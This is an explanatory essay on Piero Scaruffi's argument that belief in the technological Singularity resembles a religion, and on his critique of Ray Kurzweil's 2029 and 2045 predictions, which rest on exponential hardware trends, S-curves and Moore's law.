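# Piero Scaruffi on the Singularity as a religion, and his critique of Ray Kurzweil

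## Scaruffi, Kurzweil and the prediction in dispute

The technological Singularity is the predicted point at which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Piero Scaruffi, a writer on cognitive science who used to work in artificial intelligence, has argued since 2013 that belief in the Singularity resembles a religion and rests on weak evidence. He thinks its advocates mistake faster computers for more intelligent ones, and find their own age unique because they know little about earlier ages. His main target is Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularised the idea and predicted that the Singularity would arrive in 2045.

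In the 1980s Scaruffi worked at the AI Center of Olivetti, the Italian computer maker. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were booming at the time, but he later counted them among the field's disappointments. His author's note on AbeBooks also credits him with early Internet applications in that decade. He later published several books on AI and cognitive science, including *Thinking about Thought* (2014), which summarises the philosophical arguments for and against machine intelligence. He posts excerpts from his books on his large personal website, and he describes himself as a historian rather than a futurist.

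### The essay and the editions of the book

The earliest full version of the argument is *Why the Singularity is not Coming any Time Soon* (Scaruffi, 2013), an essay of 11 February 2013 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank friendly to human enhancement. Scaruffi reviewed the history of AI and found no new ideas since the 1980s, only cheaper and faster computers. He called the field "a colossal failure" so far. He said a conceptual breakthrough would change his mind, and that it might come from neuroscience or from another mathematician like Alan Turing.

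Within the year, Scaruffi published a book, *Demystifying Machine Intelligence*, whose subtitle begins with the essay's title. He finished a revised edition in June 2016 and renamed it *Intelligence is not Artificial*. A much longer edition came out in April 2018, and another in 2019 with a new subtitle, "Life in the Coming Age of Incredibly Stupid Machines". Chinese editions appeared in 2017 and 2020. The opening chapter of the 2016 edition repeats the first lines of the 2013 essay almost word for word. Other details changed with the news. AI's showpiece in the 2013 book's blurb is the machine that beat the world chess champion, while in the 2016 preface it is the one that beat masters of go.

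Scaruffi's web pages all carry a 2018 copyright, but much of the text is older. In the online contents of *Intelligence is not Artificial* (2018), he marks the new chapters, which include most of the history of neural networks and the pieces on AlphaZero and deepfakes. The labels are not fully reliable, since "The Accelerating Evolution of Machines" is marked as new but also appears in the 2016 printed contents. But the chapters on exponential progress, superhuman intelligence, religion and the timing of human-level AI are all in the 2016 book. Scaruffi had therefore completed his case against the Singularity a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

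Scaruffi's comparison of the Singularity to religion became firmer over the years. In 2013 it was a remark about angels and miracles. In 2016 he said the Singularity "could simply be" the latest form of an old human habit of belief. By the 2019 edition he was calling it "obviously a new form of religion", though he added that he saw nothing wrong with that.

The preface holds the shortest statement of his position. There Scaruffi (2016), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, gives five reasons for not fearing AI:

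1. On inspection, most of its achievements are not that impressive.
2. Machines owe most of their apparent intelligence to the structured environments that people build for them.
3. Progress has accelerated before, so the present is not unique.
4. Superhuman, or at least non-human, intelligence has always surrounded us. Many animals do things that the cleverest people cannot, and the clock, nearly a thousand years old, measures time as no person can.
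5. The future of human intelligence is the bigger worry. Turning machines into humans has not gone very well, he writes, while turning humans into machines, through endless rules and regulations, has been "very successful".

Scaruffi also argues that news media and universities overrate new technology, because the media need sensations and universities want start-ups. He says that "real" progress in AI has been negligible since the field was founded, partly because computing power has grown. He adds that "Singularity" and "superhuman intelligence" are not scientific terms, and that new machines will create more jobs than they destroy, and better-paid ones. Only some of these claims concern Kurzweil. Scaruffi could be right about jobs and bureaucracy and wrong about the Singularity, or the reverse.

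### Kurzweil's argument

The idea of the Singularity predates Kurzweil. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need to make, and Scaruffi traces the later movement through the roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) and the AI pioneers Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Marvin Minsky (1994). Kurzweil added a quantitative argument with dates. He had built machines that read text, recognised speech and synthesised music. In an early talk, *The Singularity*, he explained that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail for lack of a ready market and supporting technology, so an inventor has to know when both will be ready.

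Kurzweil gives his full argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use each generation of tools to make the next. They designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but by 2005 they were designing new ones on computers. Kurzweil infers from this that information technology improves exponentially, by a constant multiple in each period instead of a constant amount. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, though it is a generalisation from historical charts with a plausible mechanism, not a law in the physicist's sense.

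No single technology can sustain exponential growth. Each follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then so steeply that the growth looks exponential, then levelling off near some limit. Kurzweil answers that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so a chain of S-curves adds up to one long exponential. He counts five in computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still hold the vacuum. Transistors, which by then had a niche in portable radios, took over after about 1960. Moore's law, the observed doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, covers only the fifth curve. Kurzweil expected it to run out and three-dimensional computing to follow, so the end of Moore's law would not by itself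 refute him.

What keeps doubling through all these changes, on his account, is price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. If it doubles every *d* years, then after *t* years the same money buys 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much. Small differences in *d* matter a great deal:

| Doubling time | Growth over 20 years | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | about 1 million times | about 1.1 trillion times |
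| 16 months | about 33,000 times | about 1.1 billion times |
| 24 months | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |

In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about one year. He expected it to keep shrinking, as it had from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two in the middle, because success draws in more money for research. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he puts it at about sixteen months. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar buys some 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, which fits a sixteen-month doubling time over about eighteen years. Doubling every year would have given a factor of roughly 260,000.

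Kurzweil estimates that a machine needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what a human brain does, or 10¹⁹ if it has to copy the behaviour of every neuron in detail. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach the necessary capacity by 2010, and machines the size of a personal computer to do so by 2020.

Kurzweil conceded in the early talk that without the right software, "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He proposed to base the software on the brain. Brain scanners were improving exponentially too, and researchers already had working models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He also argued that the job was smaller than it looked. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, and perhaps 30 to 100 million after compression, far too little to specify each of the brain's hundred trillion connections. He reasoned that the brain's design must therefore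 be much simpler than the finished organ, and that engineers need only recover the design. He expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s.

The last step is the self-improvement loop. A machine with human-level abilities would also have the advantages computers already have: speed, exact memory, and the ability to copy a skill instantly from one machine to another. It could read and rewrite its own program. Each version would design a better one, and the pace of progress would no longer depend on how fast people think.

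Scaruffi's summary of Kurzweil's argument is mostly accurate but unfair in two places. He writes that Kurzweil bases his conclusions on ever more frequent news of technological achievements, and suggests that Kurzweil has confused progress with the news cycle. Kurzweil does cite such news, but he relies mainly on measurements going back decades. Scaruffi also says the loop ends in "an infinite expansion" of intelligence, but Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor, and in the 2024 book he denies that rates of change will become infinite.

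More fundamentally, Scaruffi and Kurzweil define the Singularity differently. Scaruffi means machines so intelligent that people can neither control nor understand them, while Kurzweil means a merger of people and machines. Kurzweil expects tiny machines in the bloodstream, or later a link from the brain to computers elsewhere, to extend human thought, and people to become more intelligent quickly enough to keep up. An objection to incomprehensible machine gods may therefore apply less to him than to other believers.

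### The dates

Kurzweil has two main dates. The first is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. He first gave that year in 1999 and repeated it in 2005. Lately he has given the same year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do virtually all the cognitive tasks that people do. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying on a podcast, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029". The new label changes the prediction less than it might seem, because he has always meant a demanding version of the test, which a machine could pass only with full command of language and common sense.

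Kurzweil based the second date, 2045 for the Singularity, on a calculation he made in 2005. He estimated that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world would be spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new machines would add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. He did not think this profound enough to be the Singularity. He placed that in the mid-2040s, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a single year's production to exceed all human intelligence a billion times over.

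Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. At sixteen months each, that is forty years, but Kurzweil allowed little more than a dozen. He added that special-purpose chips and borrowed idle machines might raise the early figure to 10²⁰, but that still leaves twenty doublings, or almost twenty-seven years. His original derivation of 2045 therefore requires the doubling time to keep getting shorter.

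He has nonetheless kept both dates. In the 2024 book he writes that events are "on schedule", although his test for 2045 is now that people will have extended their minds many millions of times over, which is looser than his 2005 calculation. Asked about 2045 on the American radio programme Science Friday after the book came out, he answered, "I'm sticking with that prediction". He thought the 2029 milestone would probably arrive early. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports that he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2025 that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045. In September 2026 the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still stood by both years. His contribution to Fortune's *Will AI ever attain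 consciousness?* (2026), two months later, gives no dates but repeats the idea of the merger, with AI as a way of "expanding who we are".

### What Scaruffi did not say

Scaruffi's title says the Singularity is "not coming any time soon", and he means "any time soon" literally. In the postscript that closes the 2016 book, he explains that he did not say AGI is impossible, "only that it requires a major revolution in the field". He also did not rule out superhuman intelligence, which he believes already exists in his sense of the term. He objected to exaggerating the benefits of technological progress, not to the progress itself.

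The disclaimer fits the book better than it fits the 2013 essay. In the essay, Scaruffi cited the theorems of Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing on the limits of formal logic and computation, and wrote that people can understand these theorems and machines cannot. He added that dismissing such arguments was like dismissing the evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. This is close to saying that no computer will ever think as people do. But he then turned immediately to timing, which gave both the essay and the book their titles.

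Scaruffi also softens the preface in his postscript. He called real progress in AI negligible in the preface, but now grants that there has been "a lot of progress", and credits most of it to cheaper, smaller and faster processors and to better-structured environments. The two statements are consistent only if "real" progress means new ideas, which is how he generally uses the word. He also acknowledges that AI has been useful to neuroscience and other fields.

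Scaruffi says he fears that intelligent machines "will not come soon enough". People still die of diseases and in dangerous jobs, he writes in the preface, and an ageing society will need more help from technology than it gets now. He does not share the fear that such machines will turn on people or make them superfluous.

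## The argument that the Singularity is a new religion

Scaruffi's 2013 essay and 2016 book both begin and end with religion. He thinks the arguments for the Singularity are weak, and he uses religion to explain why intelligent people accept them anyway.

### From the death of God to the machine

Scaruffi wrote in 2013 that human beings have always striven for the infinite. For most of history, that meant becoming one with the god who created the world. As atheism spread, in his account, Arthur Schopenhauer turned this striving into a "will to power", though the phrase is Friedrich Nietzsche's. Nietzsche declared God dead, and the search for the infinite passed from mystics to mathematicians. Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell, David Hilbert and others tried to make it easy to prove everything that can be proved. People were now trying to build the infinite rather than attain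 it. By 2016 Scaruffi had added that the computer was one result of this mathematical programme.

This history is tidy but imprecise. Turing devised his imaginary computing machine in 1936 to prove that one of Hilbert's goals was impossible, so the computer came as much from a discovery about limits as from any ambition to overcome them.

The 2013 essay stops there, but in the 2016 edition Scaruffi also argues that the Singularity "plays the history of religion backwards". Religion, as he sees it, assumes that people can never discover laws of nature that explain the universe, life or the soul. If people could explain something by such laws, they could also build it, and it would need no god. God is therefore the original singularity, a being that came before human intelligence, created it and infinitely exceeds it. In the Singularity story, human intelligence comes first and creates the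 superior being. In both stories, people cannot understand the greater intelligence.

The Kenyon Review (November 2013) had published a similar reversal, in which people become the Creator God by making an all-knowing successor, and then the absent God by leaving the universe to it. This version is closer to the merger that Kurzweil expects.

Scaruffi's mirror image depends on treating two kinds of ignorance as the same. Believers hold that God is beyond explanation in principle, whereas people may build a machine without understanding it just as they brewed beer for thousands of years without knowing about yeast. Engineers often build things they can't explain, and doing so requires no belief in the supernatural.

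God also grants immortality, which Scaruffi thinks is what believers really hope for. He divides the Singularity movement into optimists, who think machines will make everyone immortal, and pessimists, who think machines will kill everyone. These outcomes replace heaven and hell, but Scaruffi writes that he has yet to hear anyone say that good people will go to paradise and bad people to hell. He jokes that money may matter more than good deeds, since immortality will probably be for sale or rent, like cloud computing.

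Scaruffi could have found a test of conduct in Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that people can already "live long enough to live forever" if they slow their ageing until better therapies arrive, but that most baby boomers "won't make it" because they do not know this. He describes himself as "aggressively reprogramming" his own biochemistry with supplements and medication. An essay about Kurzweil on the Lifeboat Foundation website describes the same pattern, in which those who "live right", in a just society, will live to see the great moment. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes influential people who seem to believe in "vengeful, Old Testament–like future Gods", which implies that some people will be punished. Scaruffi is wrong on this detail, but correcting it strengthens the comparison with religion.

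### What Scaruffi borrowed and what he added

Much of the comparison comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, and Scaruffi credits him for it. Geraci's name for the movement is Apocalyptic A.I. As Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, explains, he means popular science books that promise immortality by uploading human minds into machines, and the resurrection of the dead by simulating their personalities. The main examples are by Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci finds in them the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation:

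| | Ancient apocalypses | Apocalyptic A.I. |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies |
| What will soon end it | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| What comes next | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of transcendent machines |
| How people will live there | In glorified, angelic bodies | As minds uploaded into machines |

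The table rests on a dualism in which the mind is valuable and the body is a hindrance to it. Kurzweil gives Geraci some support when he complains, in one of his book's invented dialogues, about the limitations and upkeep of "my version 1.0 body". But he also rejects what he calls an "ornate dualist view" of a spiritual level outside the material world. He calls himself a "patternist", meaning that he sees a person as a lasting pattern in changing matter.

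Geraci also writes that for Moravec and Kurzweil a replica of a person would be as good as the original, but in 2005 Kurzweil had doubts. He imagines someone scanning him in his sleep, building a perfect copy and offering to dispose of his old body. He concludes that the copy would not be him, and that destroying the original would be "the end of me". Replacing his brain bit by bit seems safer to him, since he would feel like the same person after each operation. Yet the result would be identical to the copy, and he admits that he cannot resolve the puzzle. His attention to this problem makes him seem less like someone preaching salvation by upload.

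Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence that religion shapes ideas about robots. Shinto finds spiritual power in natural and man-made objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first industrial robots. Japanese writers on robotics have also drawn on Buddhism, but escape from the body is not their theme. If the American vision followed from the technology alone, the two countries should have produced more similar stories. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so a single comparison cannot isolate the effect of religion.

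Scaruffi uses *The Future of Religion* (1985), by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, to explain who joins the new faith. They found that new religions spread first among educated people, although such people are less religious than average. They argue that church members seldom switch to another church, so a new movement recruits people who don't belong to one. In the United States, religious innovation was most common from Alaska to California, where church membership was very low. Scaruffi adds the example of spiritualism, the nineteenth-century belief in messages from the dead, which spread at first among socialists and irreligious intellectuals. The Fox sisters, its first celebrities, compared their messages to telegraphy, and its first journal was *The Spiritual Telegraph*.

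Silicon Valley, with its educated and secular workforce on the West Coast, fits Stark and Bainbridge's description of where a new religion would find recruits. But it would fit whether or not the Singularity was a religion, because the computer industry is there, and people who build computers are the most likely to take an interest in predictions about them. Scaruffi therefore still has to establish on other grounds that the movement is a religion.

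Before Scaruffi, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the Singularity a religion in an August 2010 New York Times article, "The First Church of Robotics". Scaruffi's reading list includes a 2010 piece by Lanier with a blunter title, "The Singularity Is Just a Religion for Digital Geeks". In the extracts in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), Lanier writes that computer scientists are as frightened by the human condition as anyone else and want "an answer to death". He calls the result "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture".

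Lanier cares more than Scaruffi does about how this belief affects engineering. He argues that we would see more clearly if we treated computers as passive tools. His example, in an extract in MindBlog's *The first church of robotics* (2010), is a machine that IBM had built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. He says IBM could have dropped the theatrics and presented it as an advance on Google's search engine. In a later talk for the website Edge, Lanier added an economic argument that would hold even if the Singularity came on schedule. Translators and many others supply the data behind AI systems, and the profits go to whoever runs the computers. When people say that the contributors are "helping the AI", he is reminded of labourers who built pyramids for a god while an elite benefited.

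The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* (2014) objects that the religion is much older than Lanier supposes. The historian David Noble traced a "religion of technology" back about a thousand years. Scaruffi knows Noble's book and cites other forerunners, including Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the French priest who believed the universe was evolving towards a point of superhuman intelligence. He also cites an explicitly religious present-day group, the Turing Church, which the Italian physicist Giulio Prisco founded in 2010. Its manifesto promises to "build Gods" and resurrect the dead with advanced science.

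Scaruffi's own contributions are the reversed creation story, at least in the form he gives it, and his praise for the old religions. In the book's concluding chapter, he calls them realistic because they "admitted that we all have to die" and put their hope in an afterlife. Believers in the Singularity, he argues, deny that everything ends. He says there is no evidence for immortal beings, and no science explains how anything could outlive the universe, or even the Sun.

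The physics is a fair objection to promises of literal eternity, but it doesn't rule out a life of a thousand or a million years. The compliment also doesn't fit the tradition Geraci studied. Paul told the Christians of Corinth that some of them would never die, because the end would come first and transform them. Kurzweil's hope of living until the technology arrives is very similar.

### The believers' replies

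Kurzweil had answered this charge long before Scaruffi made it. In the chapter "Ich bin ein Singularitarian" he quotes the writer George Gilder, who called his views a substitute for people who have lost their religious faith. Kurzweil finds this understandable and concedes "at least apparent similarities". But he says he was not looking for a faith, and he does not want a dogma or a cult. He studied trends in technology to time his inventions, and the larger conclusions followed. He therefore calls being a Singularitarian "not a matter of faith but one of understanding", though it leads to questions that religions have also tried to answer, such as those about death and the purpose of life.

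Scaruffi sees a fear of death behind belief in the Singularity. Kurzweil makes a similar criticism of traditional religion. He writes that one of its main roles is "deathist rationalization", by which he means persuading people that the tragedy of death is a good thing, and he sees a need for comfort behind the acceptance of death.

A few pages later Kurzweil seems to concede the point. He prints a dialogue in which Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, calls Kurzweil's optimism "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil answers, "we need a new religion". It would keep respect for consciousness from the old religions and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences, and it would have no charismatic leader. Asked whether it has a God, he says, "Not yet, but there will be", and explains that intelligence will spread through the universe until the universe wakes up.

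The two passages are compatible if faith means holding a belief without evidence, because a forecast can have a religious subject and still rest on data. Whether Kurzweil's forecast is faith in this sense depends on how he treats evidence against it, and his record is mixed. He lengthened his doubling time to fit the figures but kept the year 2045, although his original calculation no longer gave that date.

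Scaruffi is less hostile to new religions than his argument suggests. He writes that if machines one day match every human ability, this will show that people are machines too, and then "Maybe we do need a new religion" to give life meaning.

Singularity Utopia (2011), a pseudonymous campaigner for the Singularity, offers a less guarded defence in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, arguing that a technological utopia may be heavenly without being heaven, because shared features do not make two things the same. A cheetah and a car are both fast, but a car is not a cheetah. Heart transplants greatly improve people's lives, but nobody calls them miracles.

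This argument is logically sound and refutes the crude version of the charge. It does not answer Geraci, who compares a whole sequence of beliefs and argues that the later version inherited them from the earlier one. The writer who makes it also boasts that people will replace God's imaginary powers with "actual real powers" of their own, which is Scaruffi's first step, treating the infinite as something to build.

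### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Even if people believe in the Singularity because they are afraid to die, as the comparison with religion suggests, it could still happen. If that fear would produce the same number of believers whether the prediction was true or false, their belief is not evidence either way. Scaruffi can tell his readers to ignore the enthusiasm, but he needs arguments about technology to show that the Singularity is less likely.

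Geraci accepts this limit. He says the promises matter because they influence public debate and research funding, "whether or not they are plausible". Scaruffi is less careful. He calls the arguments for the Singularity "very weak" in the same sentence that compares them to prophecy, so each judgement seems to support the other.

Scaruffi's own examples show how little an idea's religious origin proves about whether it is right. He notes that Isaac Newton wrote about the prophecies of Daniel and the Apocalypse, but nobody rejects Newton's mechanics for that reason. Scaruffi also lists Konstantin Tsiolkovsky among the Russian cosmists, whose leader, the librarian Nikolai Fyodorov, wanted science to bring back the dead. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky published a proposal to explore space with rockets. Science has not yet brought anyone back from the dead, but rockets have reached space, and only physics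 could have shown which of the two ideas would work.

A motive for believing something does justify checking it more closely, since people are careless with news they want to hear. Scaruffi uses this idea well in "Between Fatima and AlphaGo", a chapter that is not in the 2016 contents. In October 1917 tens of thousands of people gathered at Fatima in Portugal because three shepherd children said the Virgin Mary would appear. Scaruffi says the crowd saw only the Sun coming out after rain, yet news of a miracle spread around the world, and sceptics had to explain why they doubted it. He thinks bloggers spread news of AI's feats in the same way. He also thinks too many of these feats are experiments that other scientists cannot repeat, and says the burden of proof belongs to the laboratory.

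This demand is reasonable, and laboratories can meet it, which nobody could do for Fatima. AlphaGo is a poor example, because it beat the go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 in games that anyone could watch live, and programmers outside Google later built strong go programs with similar methods.

The religious pattern also fits too many things. Scaruffi finds "striking similarities" between recent books warning against the power of big technology companies and medieval Christian treatises on Satan's angels, and calls these books the modern equivalent of manuals of exorcism. He describes communism as a "scientistic religion" and says medicine is the real religion of most Americans. He also recalls that the linguist Noam Chomsky called the New Atheists, writers who campaigned against religion in the 2000s, "religious fanatics", and is surprised that Chomsky, who also dismissed the Singularity, missed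 the connection. Calling Silicon Valley's prophets, its critics, communists, patients and atheists all religious does little to separate a bad forecast from a good one.

Scaruffi's account of how religion and science are related is also unsettled. In the concluding chapter he calls religion "naturally hostile" to scientific progress, because progress threatens belief in the soul and the power of priests. He suggests that much of today's rapid progress is due to the retreat of religious institutions. But in the chapter on Geraci and Stark he says that science and technology grew out of Catholic monasteries, church-controlled universities and Islamic madrasas. Both could be true if religious institutions nurtured science at one time and resisted it at another, but he does not say so. And if religion is naturally hostile to scientific progress, he needs to explain why people who know the science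 well created this new religion.

### Recent writing on AI and religion

The MIT Press Reader article endorses the comparison. It quotes the Princeton scholar Robert Orsi, who says people have always been "in relationship" with gods, angels and other supernatural beings, and it treats the future gods of Silicon Valley as the latest of them. Scaruffi similarly remarks that human brains seem programmed to believe in the supernatural. Both points have the same weakness, because the fact that people have always held such beliefs cannot show that this particular expectation is mistaken.

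Not all academic theologians start by comparing the Singularity to a religion. Peters (2025), in *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, treats AGI as a technical possibility that is unlikely with current designs but that theology should prepare for. He asks whether such a machine could have a self, and so deserve the dignity that people owe one another. He quotes a warning against "a sort of divinization of chatbots" by Christopher Reilly, who wrote *AI and Sin*, but worshipping a chatbot is different from predicting a Singularity. Peters therefore gives Scaruffi's thesis little direct support. He is closer to the question at the end of Scaruffi's chapter on Geraci and Stark, whether truly intelligent machines would become religious. Peters leaves it open, and worries that strict safety rules might prevent anyone from finding out.

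## The argument against extrapolating from faster hardware

Kurzweil's predicted dates depend on computers getting steadily cheaper and faster. Scaruffi agrees that this has happened, but he denies that it amounts to progress in intelligence and doubts that the hardware trend will continue.

### Transistors and intelligence

Scaruffi (2018), in *The Singularity as the Outcome of Exponential Progress*, a chapter from the 2016 book, calls the case for the Singularity "mostly a hardware argument". He says forecasters have been much too cautious about hardware and much too hopeful about software. A smartphone impresses him because it is small, cheap and fast, not because it does things that a computer of the 1960s could not. He finds it hard to name a program that nobody could have written fifty years earlier in Fortran, a programming language of the 1950s. If a program was not written then,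 the reason was probably cost or missing hardware. Moore's law therefore measures miniaturisation. Scaruffi wrote in 2013 that equating miniaturisation with intelligence is "like equating an improved wallet to wealth".

Scaruffi is right about Moore's law, which describes only the number of transistors on a chip. His Fortran test is weaker than it looks. Turing showed in 1936 that one general-purpose machine can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If a superintelligent program ever runs on an ordinary computer, someone could in principle have written it in Fortran too.

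Scaruffi also gets Moore's law wrong. He writes that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that processing power would double every 18 months. Moore actually predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012) traces the 18 months to David House, an Intel executive, and the now familiar two years to Moore's own revision in 1975. Doubling every year for a decade gives growth of about 1,000 times, compared with about 100 times for doubling every 18 months and 32 times for doubling every two years. The correct history would have helped Scaruffi's argument, because it shows that Moore halved his estimate of the pace within ten years.

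### Radio stations and cars

Scaruffi objects on historical grounds that exponential growth is common and temporary. *A Look at the Evidence* (2018) repeats some figures from his 2013 essay. The United States had 5 radio stations in 1921 and 525 in 1923. It built 11,200 cars in 1903 and 1.5 million in 1916.

The number of stations grew 105-fold, or about 6.7 doublings in 24 months, which makes one doubling every 3.6 months. Car output grew 134-fold, or about 7.1 doublings in 156 months, which makes one every 22 months. Scaruffi does not extend the curves, but doing so makes his point for him:

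| | Doubling time | 1929 at the same pace | Actual figure for 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radio stations | 3.6 months | 608 million | about 600 |
| US cars built per year | 22 months | 201 million | about 4.5 million |

The country had some 122 million inhabitants in 1929, so each of them would have owned five radio stations.

Both series followed S-curves. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is proportional to both the level already reached and the amount left before the ceiling. If *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness, the level at time *t* is *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))). Early on, the ceiling has little effect and the curve looks exponential. Modis calculates that when the level reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% too high. At half the ceiling, it is double the actual level.

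American car output peaked in 1973 at just under 10 million. In 1916 it was about 15% of that, and a forecaster with only the production figures could hardly have predicted when growth would slow. The number of radio stations was already close to its plateau in 1923. Stations were crowding into a narrow band of frequencies and interfering with one another, and regulators later removed some of them. An engineer could have predicted the plateau from the number of stations the band could hold, but nobody could have predicted it from the growth rate.

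Scaruffi also cites a 1960 forecast by the scientist Heinz von Foerster, who calculated that the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed recently, the population was a little over 8 billion.

These examples refute the claim that fast growth must continue. They are less effective against Kurzweil, because they measure how many people adopted something or how many units factories made. Adoption has to slow down when everyone who wants a car has one, but Kurzweil's chart tracks price-performance, which has no such limit. The cost of light or of engine power would be a closer comparison. Scaruffi says that lighting has made very little progress since the 1930s, meaning that lamps still don't match sunlight. But a modern LED gives several times as much light as a 1930s bulb for the same electricity.

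### The dispute over Kurzweil's chart

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) charts 49 well-known calculators and computers, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. It plots how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy on each, adjusted for inflation. Steady exponential growth gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line curved upwards because the doubling time was itself getting shorter.

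Scaruffi has called this chart "bogus" since 2013, because it begins with electromechanical tabulators. He compares it to measuring windmills against horses. The windmill is more powerful, but that doesn't mean windmills will keep improving by the same margin.

Comparing different computing technologies is legitimate. Horsepower ratings let buyers compare unlike engines, and a customer who needs sums done may not care whether relays or transistors do them. But the warning about the future is sound. Kurzweil's chart, for which he chose the machines himself, contains only four transitions from one technology to the next, and these do not guarantee a fifth.

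Kurzweil replies that the trend does not depend on any single technology and will outlast Moore's law, which in 2001 he expected to end "no later than the year 2019". A reader who commented on Scaruffi's 2013 essay made the same point, calling his examples "disjointed" S-curves that did not count against a trend across several technologies. Radio offers some support for this, since the United States now has about 15,000 stations, many of them on FM, which opened a new band.

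Modis has the best answer to this reply, arguing that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. Italy built its railways in three waves. In his model, the waves last longest in the middle of the larger curve and get shorter again near the ceiling. If products change three times as often as they once did, he infers that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis would therefore take the shortening intervals between technologies, which Kurzweil sees as acceleration, as a sign that growth is nearing its ceiling.

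Modis also objects to Kurzweil's talk of the "knee" of the curve, where growth suddenly becomes steep. An exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. If "knee" means the point where growth starts to affect society seriously, Modis estimates from American oil, world population and Moore's law that only another seven- to fourteenfold increase remains.

Modis's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict where growth will stop. He expected internet use to level off at about 72% of Americans and not much above 67% of people in the European Union, but around nine in ten are now online in both places. He also expected Moore's law to bring at most an eightfold increase from its 2012 level before it stopped. Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors. Its Blackwell processor, which AI companies were installing in large numbers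 in 2025, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, so each piece has about fifteen times as many as the 2012 chip. Modis is probably right that growth will eventually slow, but his method was wrong about when.

### Software and the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a more careful version of Scaruffi's complaint about software. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) accept that a Singularity might happen one day. But they argue that the software for it would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought, and that scientific breakthroughs come unpredictably. The more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves call this the "complexity brake", and think it will keep brain science from speeding up the way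 chips have.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which he wrote partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He repeated his argument that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design for the brain. He also cited a calculation by the German mathematician Martin Grötschel that a standard planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

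This is also a good reply to Scaruffi. In the later version of his chapter on the evidence, he says that progress in algorithms matters, rather than hardware or software, and asks for a diagram titled "Exponential Growth in Computational Math". A 43,000-fold gain in fifteen years equals a doubling every twelve months, which is faster than Moore's law. But the gain comes from one kind of problem, planning a factory's output, which is a long way from general intelligence.

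Scaruffi doubts Kurzweil's plan to reach AI by reverse-engineering the brain, for much the same reasons as Allen. He says that nobody has managed to simulate even the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons, and that scientists have mapped only parts of its nervous system. The second claim is wrong, because John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the worm's wiring in 1986. But this strengthens his first claim, since thirty years later researchers still could not reproduce the worm's behaviour from that map.

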